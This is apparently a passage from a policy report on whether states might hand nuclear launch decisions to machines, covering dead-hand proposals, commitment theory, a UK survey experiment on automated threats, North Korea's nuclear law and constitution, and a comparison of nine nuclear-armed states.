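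The missile defences around Moscow make that distinction less clear, because they have long included interceptors with nuclear warheads. If Russia let them fire automatically, a machine would be launching nuclear weapons, though in self-defence and over or near Russian territory. Russia's statement on human control would not clearly forbid this, since officers would have chosen to switch the system on.

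Conventional autonomous weapons that target nuclear forces are the hardest case. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked air bases that housed nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine's security service said some drones had switched to AI guidance after losing their signal. Pledges about nuclear launch do not apply to such an attack, because the attacker uses no nuclear weapon.

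The rules under discussion in Geneva would probably not prevent autonomous drone attacks on nuclear forces either. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. A parked bomber or a missile truck in a forest is a military object, often far from civilians, so a reliable drone could attack it lawfully. CSIS proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon. The software that searches for missile trucks would then get the same review as the drone. But reviewers would be applying the law of war, and would not have to consider whether a nuclear-armed state losing its missiles might fire the remaining ones while it could.

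### One agreement or two?

Cases that fall between the two fields are the best argument for handling them together. Engineers can use much the same navigation and targeting software for nuclear and conventional weapons, and armed forces run both kinds of operation over some of the same networks. Two separate agreements could fail to cover autonomous attacks on nuclear forces. Leaders also discuss the subjects together. According to Antena 3, the United States said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had talked that week about human control of autonomous weapons. An earlier meeting between the two had produced the Chinese statement about keeping AI under human control.

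A joint negotiation would be slow, however. A CCW session needs the agreement of 128 governments, and Russia held up this session on its first day by blocking the agenda. The convention's title refers only to conventional weapons, so its parties would first have to agree to discuss nuclear ones. An earlier attempt to combine the subjects failed when the nuclear clause was dropped from the 2023 declaration on military AI. If one treaty covered both, a government that wanted to be free to build autonomous drones could hold up a nuclear rule it did not strongly oppose.

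Bypassing a deadlocked forum could also achieve more on autonomous weapons than on nuclear launch. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions went outside the CCW and concluded their own treaty in 2008. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind the many states that joined it, and might shame or inconvenience some of those that did not. On nuclear launch, an agreement between even two or three nuclear-armed states could do more than a treaty among a hundred states without nuclear weapons. The treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, for example, has not changed any state's launch system.

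The case is therefore stronger for a separate nuclear agreement, starting with whichever nuclear-armed states are willing. To be useful, the agreement would have to cover more than the moment of launch and require a human order after the warning of an attack and before any nuclear detonation. That would rule out the waiting torpedo, the bomber that attacks without an order and the automatic nuclear interceptor. Russia would probably resist a ban on automatic nuclear interception, since its interceptors near Moscow would have very little time to respond.

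Autonomous attacks on nuclear forces belong in the same talks, because the victim might respond by launching its remaining nuclear missiles. But an agreement on such attacks would be much harder to reach. The United States and China would have to give up a conventional option that each might want in a war. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons and would not take part in the talks, would have little reason to spare Russian bombers that also launch conventional missiles at its cities.

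## Why would a government hand the decision to a machine?

A government might want to hand the launch decision to a machine if it feared losing its leaders or missiles before it could respond, expected to have too little time to decide, or doubted that its officers would obey a launch order. It might also want to make a threat more believable by giving up the chance to back down. A state with well-hidden submarines can deal with dead leaders and short warnings without automation. The argument about threats is harder to dismiss. In survey experiments on British citizens and members of parliament, an automated Russian threat worked somewhat better than a human one, but the results were uneven and the researchers told all participants that the machine was real.

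### When the leaders may be dead

Fear of a decapitation strike is the motive with the clearest precedent, since it was the main reason the Soviet Union built Perimeter. An attacker cannot escape retaliation by killing the few people who can order it if a machine will retaliate anyway. The machine has to survive the attack, but it can be slow, because it can wait for actual explosions before acting.

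People outside the Soviet high command have also been tempted to automate a nuclear launch. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame with 580 players to study how cyber and other new technologies affect nuclear stability. Schneider told a reporter that players who feared a total breakdown of command and control often wanted to automate the launch completely (*Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, carried by Reader Supported News). Others gave the authority to officers at the missile sites. The game is short and stressful, and players seldom explained how their automated system would work or whether anyone could build it before the crisis ended. It therefore shows what people choose under pressure, whereas the Soviet high command had years to think about an automatic trigger and most likely rejected it.

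Singer (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that no leader would hand the decision to a machine, because elected leaders who proposed it would face a public outcry and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to let anyone else decide. Singer adds that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces found none that sought AI for nuclear decisions.

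This argument is persuasive about a machine that would overrule or replace a living leader, but less so about one that would act only after the leader's death, when there is no power left to give up. A leader might even see such a machine as a way of keeping control, because it would carry out the leader's instructions and nobody else's. Eisenhower, an elected president, gave up part of the decision by pre-delegating it to his commanders.

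### Too few minutes to decide

The best-known argument for an American machine is that the United States has less and less time to respond to an attack. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American specialists in deterrence, call this "attack-time compression" in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States, and missiles cut the warning time to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin expected newer weapons to cut it further. They quote an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at at least five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles can avoid radar by flying low and taking roundabout routes. An attacker could use either kind of missile to destroy command centres before the main attack.

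They set out three conventional remedies and found drawbacks in each. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains, but it would have to accept the deaths of many Americans before it responded. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent, but they called this contrary to American values. Or it could place similar weapons close to Russia and China, hoping that shared danger would bring both countries to negotiate, but one refusal could ruin the plan.

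Their fourth option was an AI-based command system. The president would choose responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, pick the response that fitted and direct forces to carry it out. They conceded that AI "is no panacea" and said their main concern was the shrinking time, whichever remedy the government chose.

They made a firmer and more specific proposal about five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A newly elected president would sit down with advisers in peacetime, go through possible attacks and choose a response to each. During a real attack, the system's "manual" mode would remind the president of the response chosen for the closest scenario. In "automatic" mode, the system would match the attack to a chosen response and authorise the launch itself. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree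 on each assessment, and a person would step in if they did not. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy it was on.

Lowther and McGiffin say this avoids giving AI the authority to decide, because the president has already decided. But in automatic mode the weapons could launch even if everyone with authority did nothing, so the president would have delegated launch authority to the system. The proposal is also riskier than Perimeter in one respect, because it would launch on its own assessment of weapons still in flight, whereas Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions.

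Part of their argument doesn't depend on automation. They point out that presidents do not take part in the regular exercises and would face the decision without having practised it. A president could practise, choose preferred responses in peacetime and use the manual mode even if there were no automatic one.

### Would submarines be enough?

The main reply is that the United States does not need to launch quickly, because its submarines could retaliate later. Horowitz told Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, that a state with a secure second strike can probably absorb some loss of warning time. Lowther and McGiffin answer, as Field reports it, that a second strike means a first strike has already happened. That is true, but an automatic launch would not stop the missiles already on their way, so most of the people under attack would be no safer. It would use American missiles that might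 otherwise be destroyed in their silos, and might hit some enemy missiles still in theirs.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, doubts that the new Russian weapons have changed much. Avangard, a glider launched by a ballistic missile, is slower over a long route than an ordinary ballistic warhead, so leaders would have more time to move or give orders. The Poseidon torpedo could hit coastal cities and submarine bases, but it could not reach the headquarters of American nuclear forces in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines have threatened Washington for decades. O'Brien thinks Russia built these weapons to get past American missile defences.

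Singer disagrees about gliders, saying they can manoeuvre around sensors and come much closer before anyone detects them, leaving less than ten minutes to decide. The two accounts may describe different moments. Heat-sensing satellites would still detect the rocket that launches a glider, so the first warning would come early. Radar would pick up the low-flying glider late, so confirming the attack and predicting its target would take longer. A president would then be in doubt for longer, which is a poor reason to install a machine that launches on warning.

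O'Brien also lists cheaper ways to preserve command. The United States could use more mobile command posts, give submarine commanders letters of last resort like Britain's, or restore mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft so it could stay up longer. Each deals with the loss of leaders or communications without letting software start a nuclear war.

Retaliation from submarines depends on their staying hidden. Gottemoeller (2021) warns in *The Standstill Conundrum* that new sensors and analysis of very large data sets may expose both submarines and mobile missiles, leaving states unsure they could respond to a first strike. The former officials who spoke to ChinaTalk disagreed about how soon this might happen. McGuire said the United States could not count on hiding such large vessels over the next five to ten years, while Vaddi did not think detection on that scale was close.

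If submarines became easy to find, the case for launching quickly would be much stronger. Even then, a government could first try to make its submarines harder to track or spread its weapons among more of them. An attacker would also have to destroy all the submarines at nearly the same time, since any that survived could retaliate. For now, the ability of submarines to survive an attack and retaliate answers Lowther and McGiffin's argument about the United States, but it doesn't help a government whose few weapons are on land and easy to find.

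### Officers who might not obey

A leader might also want a machine because officers could refuse to launch. According to McGuire, Russia has an automated system because its leaders do not trust their people to use the weapon. He says American commanders, by contrast, train for a launch order and would very probably follow it.

Perimeter fits this explanation only partly. It bypassed the missile crews but left the final step to a few people in a bunker. A leadership that distrusted all its officers would probably not have done that, although it could choose and watch three or four people much more carefully than it could every silo crew.

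Replacing officers with a machine also makes a leader dependent on the programmers who write the launch conditions, the technicians who maintain the sensors, and whoever holds the codes. Any of them could quietly disable or alter the system, and the leader might find a change in software harder to detect than a disloyal general.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

In commitment theory, giving up a choice can be an advantage. Suppose one nuclear-armed state threatens another with a nuclear strike over territory. Because the target can retaliate, carrying out the threat would be disastrous for the state that made it, so the target may conclude that the threat is a bluff. If the threatening state could make the strike automatic, the target could no longer rely on that state to hold back.

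The American economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other, he can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve or crash. The move fails if the other driver does not see it, or has just thrown out a wheel too. Two states with automatic launch systems could both be unable to give way, each having assumed that the other still could.

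Schelling also described a weaker kind of threat that "leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz illustrate it with his example of two climbers roped together. A climber's threat to jump is not believable, since both would die. But a climber who steps closer to the edge makes an accident more likely, and the other may give in to end the danger. An automatic launch system would both commit a state to strike if the enemy crossed a line and create some risk of a strike even if the enemy did not.

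In 1960 Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, took commitment to its extreme by imagining a "doomsday machine". A computer connected to sensors would set off enough weapons to kill everyone on earth if an enemy committed some forbidden act. Kahn meant it as a caricature of deterrence and opposed building it because nobody could control the outcome if the threat failed or the machine went wrong. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* made the idea famous four years later.

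A state can also make a nuclear threat believable by putting forces on high alert, threatening in public so that backing down is embarrassing, or giving launch authority to junior officers. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Delegating Destruction* that a person must still choose to launch in all of these cases. A computer would not hold back for fear of the consequences, so a threat that depends on one should be more believable.

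The advantage should be greatest where a threat is otherwise least believable. Most people already expect a nuclear-armed state to retaliate for a nuclear attack on its cities, so a machine adds little credibility if the state's leaders and forces are likely to survive. Few would expect a state to risk its own destruction to keep a piece of someone else's territory, so a machine could add more in that case. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, therefore worry that a government could use a similar system to protect an invasion, whereas Perimeter and the Lowther-McGiffin proposal were both meant to deter nuclear attack. A state that is losing a conventional war, or has weaker conventional forces, might be the most tempted, though Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to go that far.

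### The Estonia experiment

No state has openly made an automated nuclear threat, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the theory with a hypothetical one in *Delegating Destruction*. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine is over, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. Putin warns that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

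In the human version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, Russia's AI would launch a weapon by itself if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the automated group also read that the system was on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would strike if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether Britain should cross it.

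The researchers ran the experiment three times. In the second and third, they dropped the sentences saying that Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because these might have exaggerated the contrast.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would strike if NATO crossed the line | Support for crossing the line | Fear of an accidental strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation (p < .001) | Lower with automation (p < .05) | Over 13 points higher with automation |
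| About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher with automation |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | 39.1% automated, 38.5% human; not significant | About 9 points lower with automation (p ≈ .02) | 28.2% automated, 26.3% human; not significant |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if automation had no effect. We can work backwards from these p-values to rough 95% confidence intervals. The interval for the 12.3-point difference in the first experiment is no wider than about 5 to 20 points, and the interval for the nine-point difference among MPs runs from roughly 1 to 17 points. Nine points in a sample of 117 is about ten people.

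In the first experiment, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the human version. But 42% to 47% still supported crossing it, depending on the version.

The results for MPs are harder to interpret. They were less willing to defy the automated threat but no more inclined to believe that Russia would carry it out, whereas commitment theory predicts that people back down because they find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought an unprecedented machine would make backing down easier to explain to voters. The sample was small, so the result could also be due to chance.

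Making the threat explicit also did more than automating it. In *Out of the Loop*, the 2025 version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz measured the MPs' reluctance to defy Putin on a seven-point scale. An explicit human threat raised the score by 0.39 points over a vague warning, and automating the threat raised it by another 0.18 points (p ≈ .04). A government could therefore get most of the effect by making an explicit threat without automating it.

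The experiment has other limits. Survey respondents do not face the pressure of a real crisis, and most MPs are not nuclear experts and would not make the decision. Each MP read both versions, so seeing the contrast may have influenced the answers, although the paper cites research supporting this kind of design. The scenario covers one aggressor, one target country and one crisis. It compares a machine with Putin himself, so it does not show whether a machine would be more frightening than an officer with standing orders to launch. Above all, in the scenario the respondents' own intelligence agencies had confirmed that the machine was real and switched on, and a real government might never get that confirmation.

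### What the threat costs

The following numbers are purely illustrative. A defender should back down if

p × L > V

where p is the chance of a strike that the defender expects after standing firm, L is the loss from a strike, and V is the value of standing firm. With a loss of 100 and a stake of 10, the threshold is 10%. If the defender puts the chance at 5%, the expected loss is 5 and standing firm is worth it. If automation raises the chance to 20%, the expected loss is 20 and the defender should back down.

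The same increase from, say, 40% to 55% would make no difference, because both are above the threshold. The MPs' average estimate was about 39%. By this formula, an MP who gave that estimate and still wanted to defend Estonia must have valued standing firm at more than 39% of the loss from a strike. Such MPs may have feared that giving in would invite further threats, which would add to V.

Accidents complicate the calculation. Suppose the machine might also misfire while the defender was complying, with probability a. Backing down would then remove only part of the danger, and the condition would become

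(p − a) × L > V

If p is 20% and a is 12%, the difference is only 8%, so the defender should stand firm after all. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents might make a target more willing to back down. That would be true if backing down led the threatener to switch the machine off, but a machine that stayed on could cause an accident whether or not the target backed down.

The threatener has its own risks to consider. Suppose it gains 10 if the defender backs down and loses 100 if its own weapons launch, because the defender would retaliate. Suppose also that the machine is certain to launch if the defender crosses the line, and that its chance of misfiring during the crisis is 2%. If the defender backs down, the threatener can expect about 10 − 2 = 8. If the defender stands firm, it loses 100. With q as the chance that the defender stands firm, the threatener breaks even when

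8 × (1 − q) = 100 × q

which gives a q of about 7%. Switching on the machine makes sense only if defiance is less likely than that. A leader who makes an ordinary threat and meets defiance can still decide not to launch, at the cost of some embarrassment.

### A machine the enemy has to believe in

A secret machine cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, though it might still reassure a country's leaders or retaliate if they were killed. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but not yet announced it when a rogue American general orders an attack. As Field recalls, the title character complains that "the whole point of the Doomsday Machine is lost" if its owners keep it secret.

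An announcement alone proves little. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could test the system, commit itself in public or warn its target in private. But a test, like the Soviet one in 1984, would not reveal whether a machine or an officer had sent the signal, or whether the system would be switched on in a later crisis. Publishing the design would be more convincing, but it would also help an enemy attack the system or feed it false data.

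The hardest thing to prove is that nobody can turn the machine off. Any sensible leader would want an off switch in case of a false alarm, and the enemy would know that. An enemy that suspected there was a switch could expect the leader to use it at the last moment, so the threat would again depend on a human choice. A leader who really removed the switch would have a more believable threat but no way to stop a mistake.

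Outsiders can check so little that a government could claim to have a machine without building one. In the illustrative example, a defender who thought a real machine was certain to launch would have to back down if there was even a 10% chance that the claim was true. The bluffing government would run no risk of a misfire and could retreat if the defender stood firm. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt could weaken an automated threat, but argue that even an uncertain claim might frighten a target. Their experiment removed that doubt, so it cannot show how much the doubt would matter.

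Bluffing would also make real machines more dangerous. If several governments claimed to have such a machine and one was caught lying, defenders would have good reason to doubt the others. A government with a working system might then face an enemy who crossed the line expecting a bluff. If the machine had no off switch, it would launch, whereas a leader who had been bluffing could still back down.

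## Which states are most likely to do it?

North Korea has the strongest motive to automate a nuclear launch, and Russia has the most suitable equipment. No public evidence shows that either has given the final decision to a machine. A 2022 North Korean law requires a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command, but this most likely means orders that officers would carry out. The other seven nuclear-armed states have weaker reasons to automate, better alternatives, or both. The evidence for all these judgements is thin because governments keep their launch arrangements secret.

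### Distrust from outside and from inside

A state can be "low-trust" because other governments doubt its restraint, which may be because it has made no pledge of human control, broken earlier pledges or disclosed little about its forces. It can also be "low-trust" because its ruler distrusts the officers and officials who would carry out a launch order. Either kind of distrust can exist without the other, though people often assume that they go together, especially in dictatorships. Israel has said nothing about human control and discloses almost nothing about its weapons, but there is no sign that its leaders expect their officers to disobey. During the Cold War, the American government put coded locks on its nuclear weapons because it did not trust everyone who handled them, even though it was open enough with Moscow to tell it about the American airborne command post.

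A ruler's distrust of officers can make automation more or less attractive. A machine that bypasses officers appeals to a ruler who fears they will refuse to fire. But if the ruler fears that they will fire without orders, or use the weapons to seize power, the usual safeguards are locks, separate storage for warheads and a launch order that only the ruler can give. A machine that could fire by itself would undo those safeguards.

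Specialists disagree about which fear would prevail in an authoritarian state. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, suggests that such regimes might find AI-enabled automation increasingly attractive for keeping command centralised. Singer expects authoritarian rulers to keep such decisions for themselves. A machine that acted only after the ruler's death would in principle satisfy both concerns, but no sensor can detect that death directly. Sensors can register explosions or a loss of contact, and the system could mistake a ruler cut off in a bunker for a dead one. Any ruler who installed such a machine would have to accept the risk that it might fire while the ruler was alive and trying to prevent a war.

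*A Stable Nuclear Future?* predicts that states will see less benefit in automation if they are confident they can retaliate, and will accept more risk if their forces are vulnerable. A government that feels insecure might automate its early warning, use machines to choose targets, deploy uncrewed nuclear delivery vehicles or adopt a more automated launch posture. Most of these steps leave launch authority with people, so even a very insecure government could automate a good deal without letting a machine start a nuclear war.

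### What North Korea's law and constitution provide

North Korea replaced its 2013 nuclear law on 8 September 2022. The new law gives Kim Jong Un "monolithic command" and "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. If an attack by hostile forces places the command and control system "in danger", the law requires that a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance". Davenport (2022) notes in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* that this provision was new and interprets it as a warning that killing the leadership would not prevent nuclear retaliation.

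North Korea's nuclear law was a response to South Korea's "Kill Chain" plan, which calls for striking the North's missiles, and possibly its leaders, if a North Korean attack appears imminent. Kim named the plan in his speech on the law, according to *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law* (Smith, 2022).

North Korea's law sets a much looser condition for a strike than the Soviet Perimeter system did. Perimeter was designed to detect nuclear explosions, whereas the law requires only an attack that endangers the command system. A conventional missile aimed at a headquarters would qualify, and a cyberattack might too. The law separately permits first use in several situations, including a crisis that threatens the state's existence or the people's safety. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* argues that even a domestic political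 or economic crisis could meet that description.

North Korea's parliament revised the constitution on 23 March 2026, and South Korea's government released a copy in early May. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) compares the new Article 89 with the old wording. Under the new article, the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the post that Kim holds, commands the nuclear forces and "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. The article contains no order for an automatic strike.

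Several news reports that May confused the revised constitution with the nuclear law. Fox News quoted the automatic-strike wording as an "updated provision" in a story about the revised constitution. Bulin's headline was *North Korea's constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*. The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* attributed almost the same words to Article 3 of the nuclear law, then quoted the historian Andrei Lankov as saying the policy was now "enshrined in the constitution". The quoted wording differs from the 2022 version only in the way two translations of the same sentence might. Most likely, South Korean officials briefed reporters on Article 89 and the older law together, and some reporters merged them.

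North Korea published its own text on Naenara, an official website, on 10 November, according to Reddy (2026) in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy* reports that this text contains the same power to delegate and largely matches the version released in Seoul. The missing passages concern cabinet resolutions and the election of lay judges. Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, lists Kim's wider nuclear authority among the main changes and does not mention an automatic strike. The automatic strike therefore rests on the 2022 law, while the constitution allows Kim to hand the decision to other people.

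Article 89 says Kim "may" delegate, which leaves him free never to do so. The Institute for the Study of War's commentary says he "should", which would make delegation a duty, but the text it prints does not require it. The institute also calls the article North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the article probably changes nothing in practice, because wartime delegation had most likely been in place for years and appeared in the 2022 law. The quoted parts of that law support the institute's claim that the wording is new, because they give the command organisation a role in assisting Kim but no power to decide in his place, though secret plans may well have gone further.

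### Does "automatic" mean a machine?

"Automatically" could describe three arrangements. A machine could detect the attack and launch the weapons. Officers could carry out a standing order from Kim to launch once they learn that its condition has been met. Or Kim could delegate the decision in advance, so that an officer judges the situation and decides whether to fire.

Two American defence researchers, Smith and Bernstein (2022), studied the problem for 18 months just before the law appeared, interviewing more than 20 specialists for *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control*. In what they call the "automatic" model, Kim prepares or records an order in advance, for example to launch every available weapon from set sites at set targets. The order goes out when he fears that an attack is about to remove him from command, and no machine makes any of the decisions.

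38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, a follow-up to that study, concludes that the new law largely adopts this model. The law gives the command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, a part in "the whole course from decision concerning nuclear weapons to execution", which suggests that people would be in the loop. But the article finds nothing to suggest that they could reconsider the plan; their job would be to get the order out quickly.

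When the law passed, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also thought a technical system like Perimeter was unlikely. He told Smith he expected "organizational steps", such as a senior party official confirming that Kim had died and thereby authorising the weapons' release. That official would have more room for judgement than the officers in the standing-order model, because the official would have to decide when the evidence of Kim's death was good enough. After the 2026 revision, Park Won-gon, a professor at Ewha Womans University, said the framework could let a response proceed automatically even if Kim could not decide (Kwon, 2026, *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers*). His remark fits any of the three arrangements.

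The evidence best supports standing orders. The law sets up a group of people to help carry out a launch, and no source describes a sensor network or computer that could launch without them. Smith and Bernstein suggest that Kim might keep warheads and missiles in separate places under separate chains of command. If he does, no computer could start a nuclear war until people had put the weapons together. But APLN points out that the law requires the forces to be ready to launch on order "in any conditions and circumstances", which is hard to do if the warheads are stored separately. Kim could also remove this obstacle by ordering the weapons assembled in a crisis.

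### Why Kim might still want one

A standing order would not be enough if a missile killed Kim before he could send it. The officers would then need another way to know when to launch. He could name a successor, but Smith and Bernstein think this would be his riskiest option politically, because an heir can become a rival. Most of the specialists they interviewed expected him to choose his sister, Kim Yo Jong, if he chose anyone. To survive, a successor might also decide not to retaliate.

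Kim also has reasons not to give his generals the power to launch. He has replaced his senior commanders far more often than his father and grandfather did, which Smith and Bernstein take as a sign of distrust. They add that if Kim admitted that others could make the state's gravest decision, people might wonder why he had to make all the lesser ones. With a machine, he would not have to rely on an heir or an independent general, so North Korea has the clearest motive of the nine states to use one. But Kim's desire for sole control also gives him a reason to reject a device that might fire while he was alive.

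Recent events have probably strengthened his fear of decapitation. In The News International, Lankov called Iran "the wake-up call" because American and Israeli attacks had killed much of its leadership at once.

North Korea's new weapons create pressure to delegate launch authority to human commanders. In February 2026 it displayed 50 launchers for 600-millimetre nuclear-capable rockets. Kelly, a specialist on North Korea at Pusan National University, argues that a war could cut Pyongyang off from such weapons, making them useless unless front-line commanders had authority to fire. Smith and Bernstein describe a possible compromise in which Kim delegates control of short-range weapons to selected units and keeps control of long-range missiles himself. The arsenal is also growing. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that North Korea has 60 to 100 weapons and can produce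 material for another 7 to 18 a year. A larger and more scattered force is harder to destroy in one attack, which reduces the need for an instant response, but it also gives Kim more units to stay in contact with.

Limited computing power would not stop Kim Jong Un from automating a nuclear launch. *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, a column by a South Korean political scientist, says the country lacks advanced AI chips but uses older processors for reconnaissance images, target tracking and drones. A trigger like Perimeter's needs no AI. North Korea would have more trouble building sensors that could tell an attack on its leaders from an accident or an ordinary power cut, and the law's vague condition makes that harder.

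### The nine states compared

The table applies the same four questions to each state. "Means" refers to the ability to build a simple conditional trigger, which would be easy for any country that can build a nuclear missile. The ratings are judgements, and a state's row could be wrong if that state has a secret programme.

| State | Motive | Means | Stated policy | Evidence of an automatic trigger |
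|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Strong: fear of attacks on Kim, few people he trusts | Adequate, though weak in sensors and AI | No pledge; law orders an "automatic" strike | Legal wording that probably means standing orders |
| Russia | Moderate: fear of decapitation, but forces that can survive | Strong: command rockets already exist | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" | Conflicting testimony about the 1980s |
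| China | Moderate and perhaps rising | Strong | Human control over "the decision" | None |
| Pakistan | Moderate: little warning time, weapons near the front | Adequate | Supports the principle without an explicit promise | None |
| India | Weak: plans to retaliate after an attack | Adequate | Nuclear decisions stay under human control | None |
| Israel | Weak while no neighbour has nuclear weapons | Strong | No statement | None |
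| United States | Weak while its submarines stay hidden | Strong | A human in the loop | Proposals from outside government |
| United Kingdom | Very weak | Strong | Human control at every critical step | None |
| France | Very weak | Strong | Human control at every critical step | None |

### Russia and China

Russia would have the least new work to do. It inherited the command rockets, and if the crew in the bunker still makes the final choice, engineers would only have to replace that choice with an automatic signal. Its leaders also inherited the Soviet fear of decapitation. But Russia has missile submarines and truck-mounted missiles, so it does not depend on retaliating within minutes. In the early 1980s, the Soviet high command had weaker early warning and faced a tenser rivalry, yet it most likely still rejected the automatic trigger. Russia's recent statement about human judgement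 is vague enough to permit such a trigger, but that is poor evidence that Russia has built one.

The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, says that Russian hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons leave people less time to check an alert. That gives Russia's opponents a stronger motive to automate, but it would make Russia more likely to automate only if its opponents had similar weapons.

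China is harder to assess because its nuclear posture is changing. For decades it kept a small force and planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later, so it had little need to decide quickly. The US Defense Department's annual reports on China's armed forces describe a move towards what Chinese texts call an early-warning counterstrike, in which China would launch missiles from their silos before the enemy's warheads landed. A leader who adopts this posture has only minutes to decide, and may want software to identify an attack and prepare a response. Letting software decide to launch would be a further step, which launching on warning does not require.

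China's command arrangements give it reasons both for and against automating a nuclear launch. Singer explains that under the "Chairman Responsibility System", only Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a launch. The Modern War Institute finds no sign that China has pre-delegated this power in case an attack kills the leadership, and notes that China has kept warheads apart from missiles. An enemy could therefore hope to paralyse the force by killing Xi, which gives China a reason to want a machine that could act in his place. Xi also seems to have doubts about the missile force, whose commanders he has repeatedly removed since 2023. But he has kept a great deal of authority for himself and would give up much of it by switching on such a machine, and fewer people could persuade him to do it.

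According to the Irregular Warfare Center, Beijing is "building the capabilities while declining to define the limits". This fairly describes China's wider military use of AI, but it is too sweeping for nuclear launch, where Xi accepted a limit on the decision in 2024. The weakness of that promise is that its terms are undefined. Singer's search of military procurement requests found no interest in AI for nuclear decisions, which is some evidence that China is keeping the promise, though the most secret projects are the least likely to appear in such requests.

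### Pakistan, India and Israel

Pakistan faces a larger Indian army and has built short-range nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. One of them, the Nasr missile, has a range of about 60 or 70 kilometres, so it would have to operate close to the fighting. Units there could lose contact with the leadership or be overrun before an order arrived. Pakistani officials insist that a national command authority keeps central control, but outside analysts have long worried that the government would have to give commanders more freedom in a crisis.

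That danger comes mainly from delegation to people rather than machines. A machine guarding a front line would have to distinguish an invasion from a raid and decide how far Indian tanks had to advance before it used a nuclear weapon. That is far harder than detecting a nuclear explosion. A better argument for automation is the fear that an attack could kill Pakistan's leaders before they could respond. Missiles can cross between the two countries in minutes, and in May 2025 India struck an air base at Rawalpindi, near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear forces. However, Pakistan's armed forces dominate its nuclear policy, so the officers deciding whether to adopt such a system would be the ones it replaced.

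India has less reason to let AI make launch decisions. After its nuclear tests in 1998 it promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and its doctrine is to retaliate after an attack. It has a few missile submarines, and its tradition of close civilian control makes delegation to officers or machines unattractive. If China or Pakistan became able to find its submarines and destroy its command centres, India would have more reason to delegate.

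Israel is the clearest example of a state that outsiders cannot check but that has little reason to automate. None of its regional enemies has nuclear weapons, and specialists widely believe that Israeli submarines could launch nuclear missiles in reply to a nuclear attack. Israel's motive would become stronger if Iran or another rival acquired a nuclear arsenal, because a few nuclear weapons could destroy its government and main cities. Israel has already used AI extensively to find targets for conventional strikes. Its government would probably stay silent about any change in its nuclear launch system, as it does now.

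### The Western states, and how Moscow and Beijing see them

The United States could build almost any of these systems, and Lowther and McGiffin have urged it to build one. But it has little need for one as long as its submarines can survive an attack, and automating the launch would break or strain the most detailed pledge any state has made on human control. The Irregular Warfare Center reports that the 2023 declaration on military AI remains in force but seems to receive little attention, and that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan does not cover nuclear command. This is weak evidence of a change in policy, because the same administration restated the human-in-the-loop promise in 2026.

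American arrangements also leave less to human choice than the pledge suggests. *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020), a critique of the American nuclear posture, describes a force of about a thousand weapons on launch-ready alert with a "momentum of its own". Its procedures steer decisions towards prepared plans, so in a confrontation the president might become "the steamrolled party". A government with such a posture may feel little need for an automatic trigger, since it can already expect a very fast human response.

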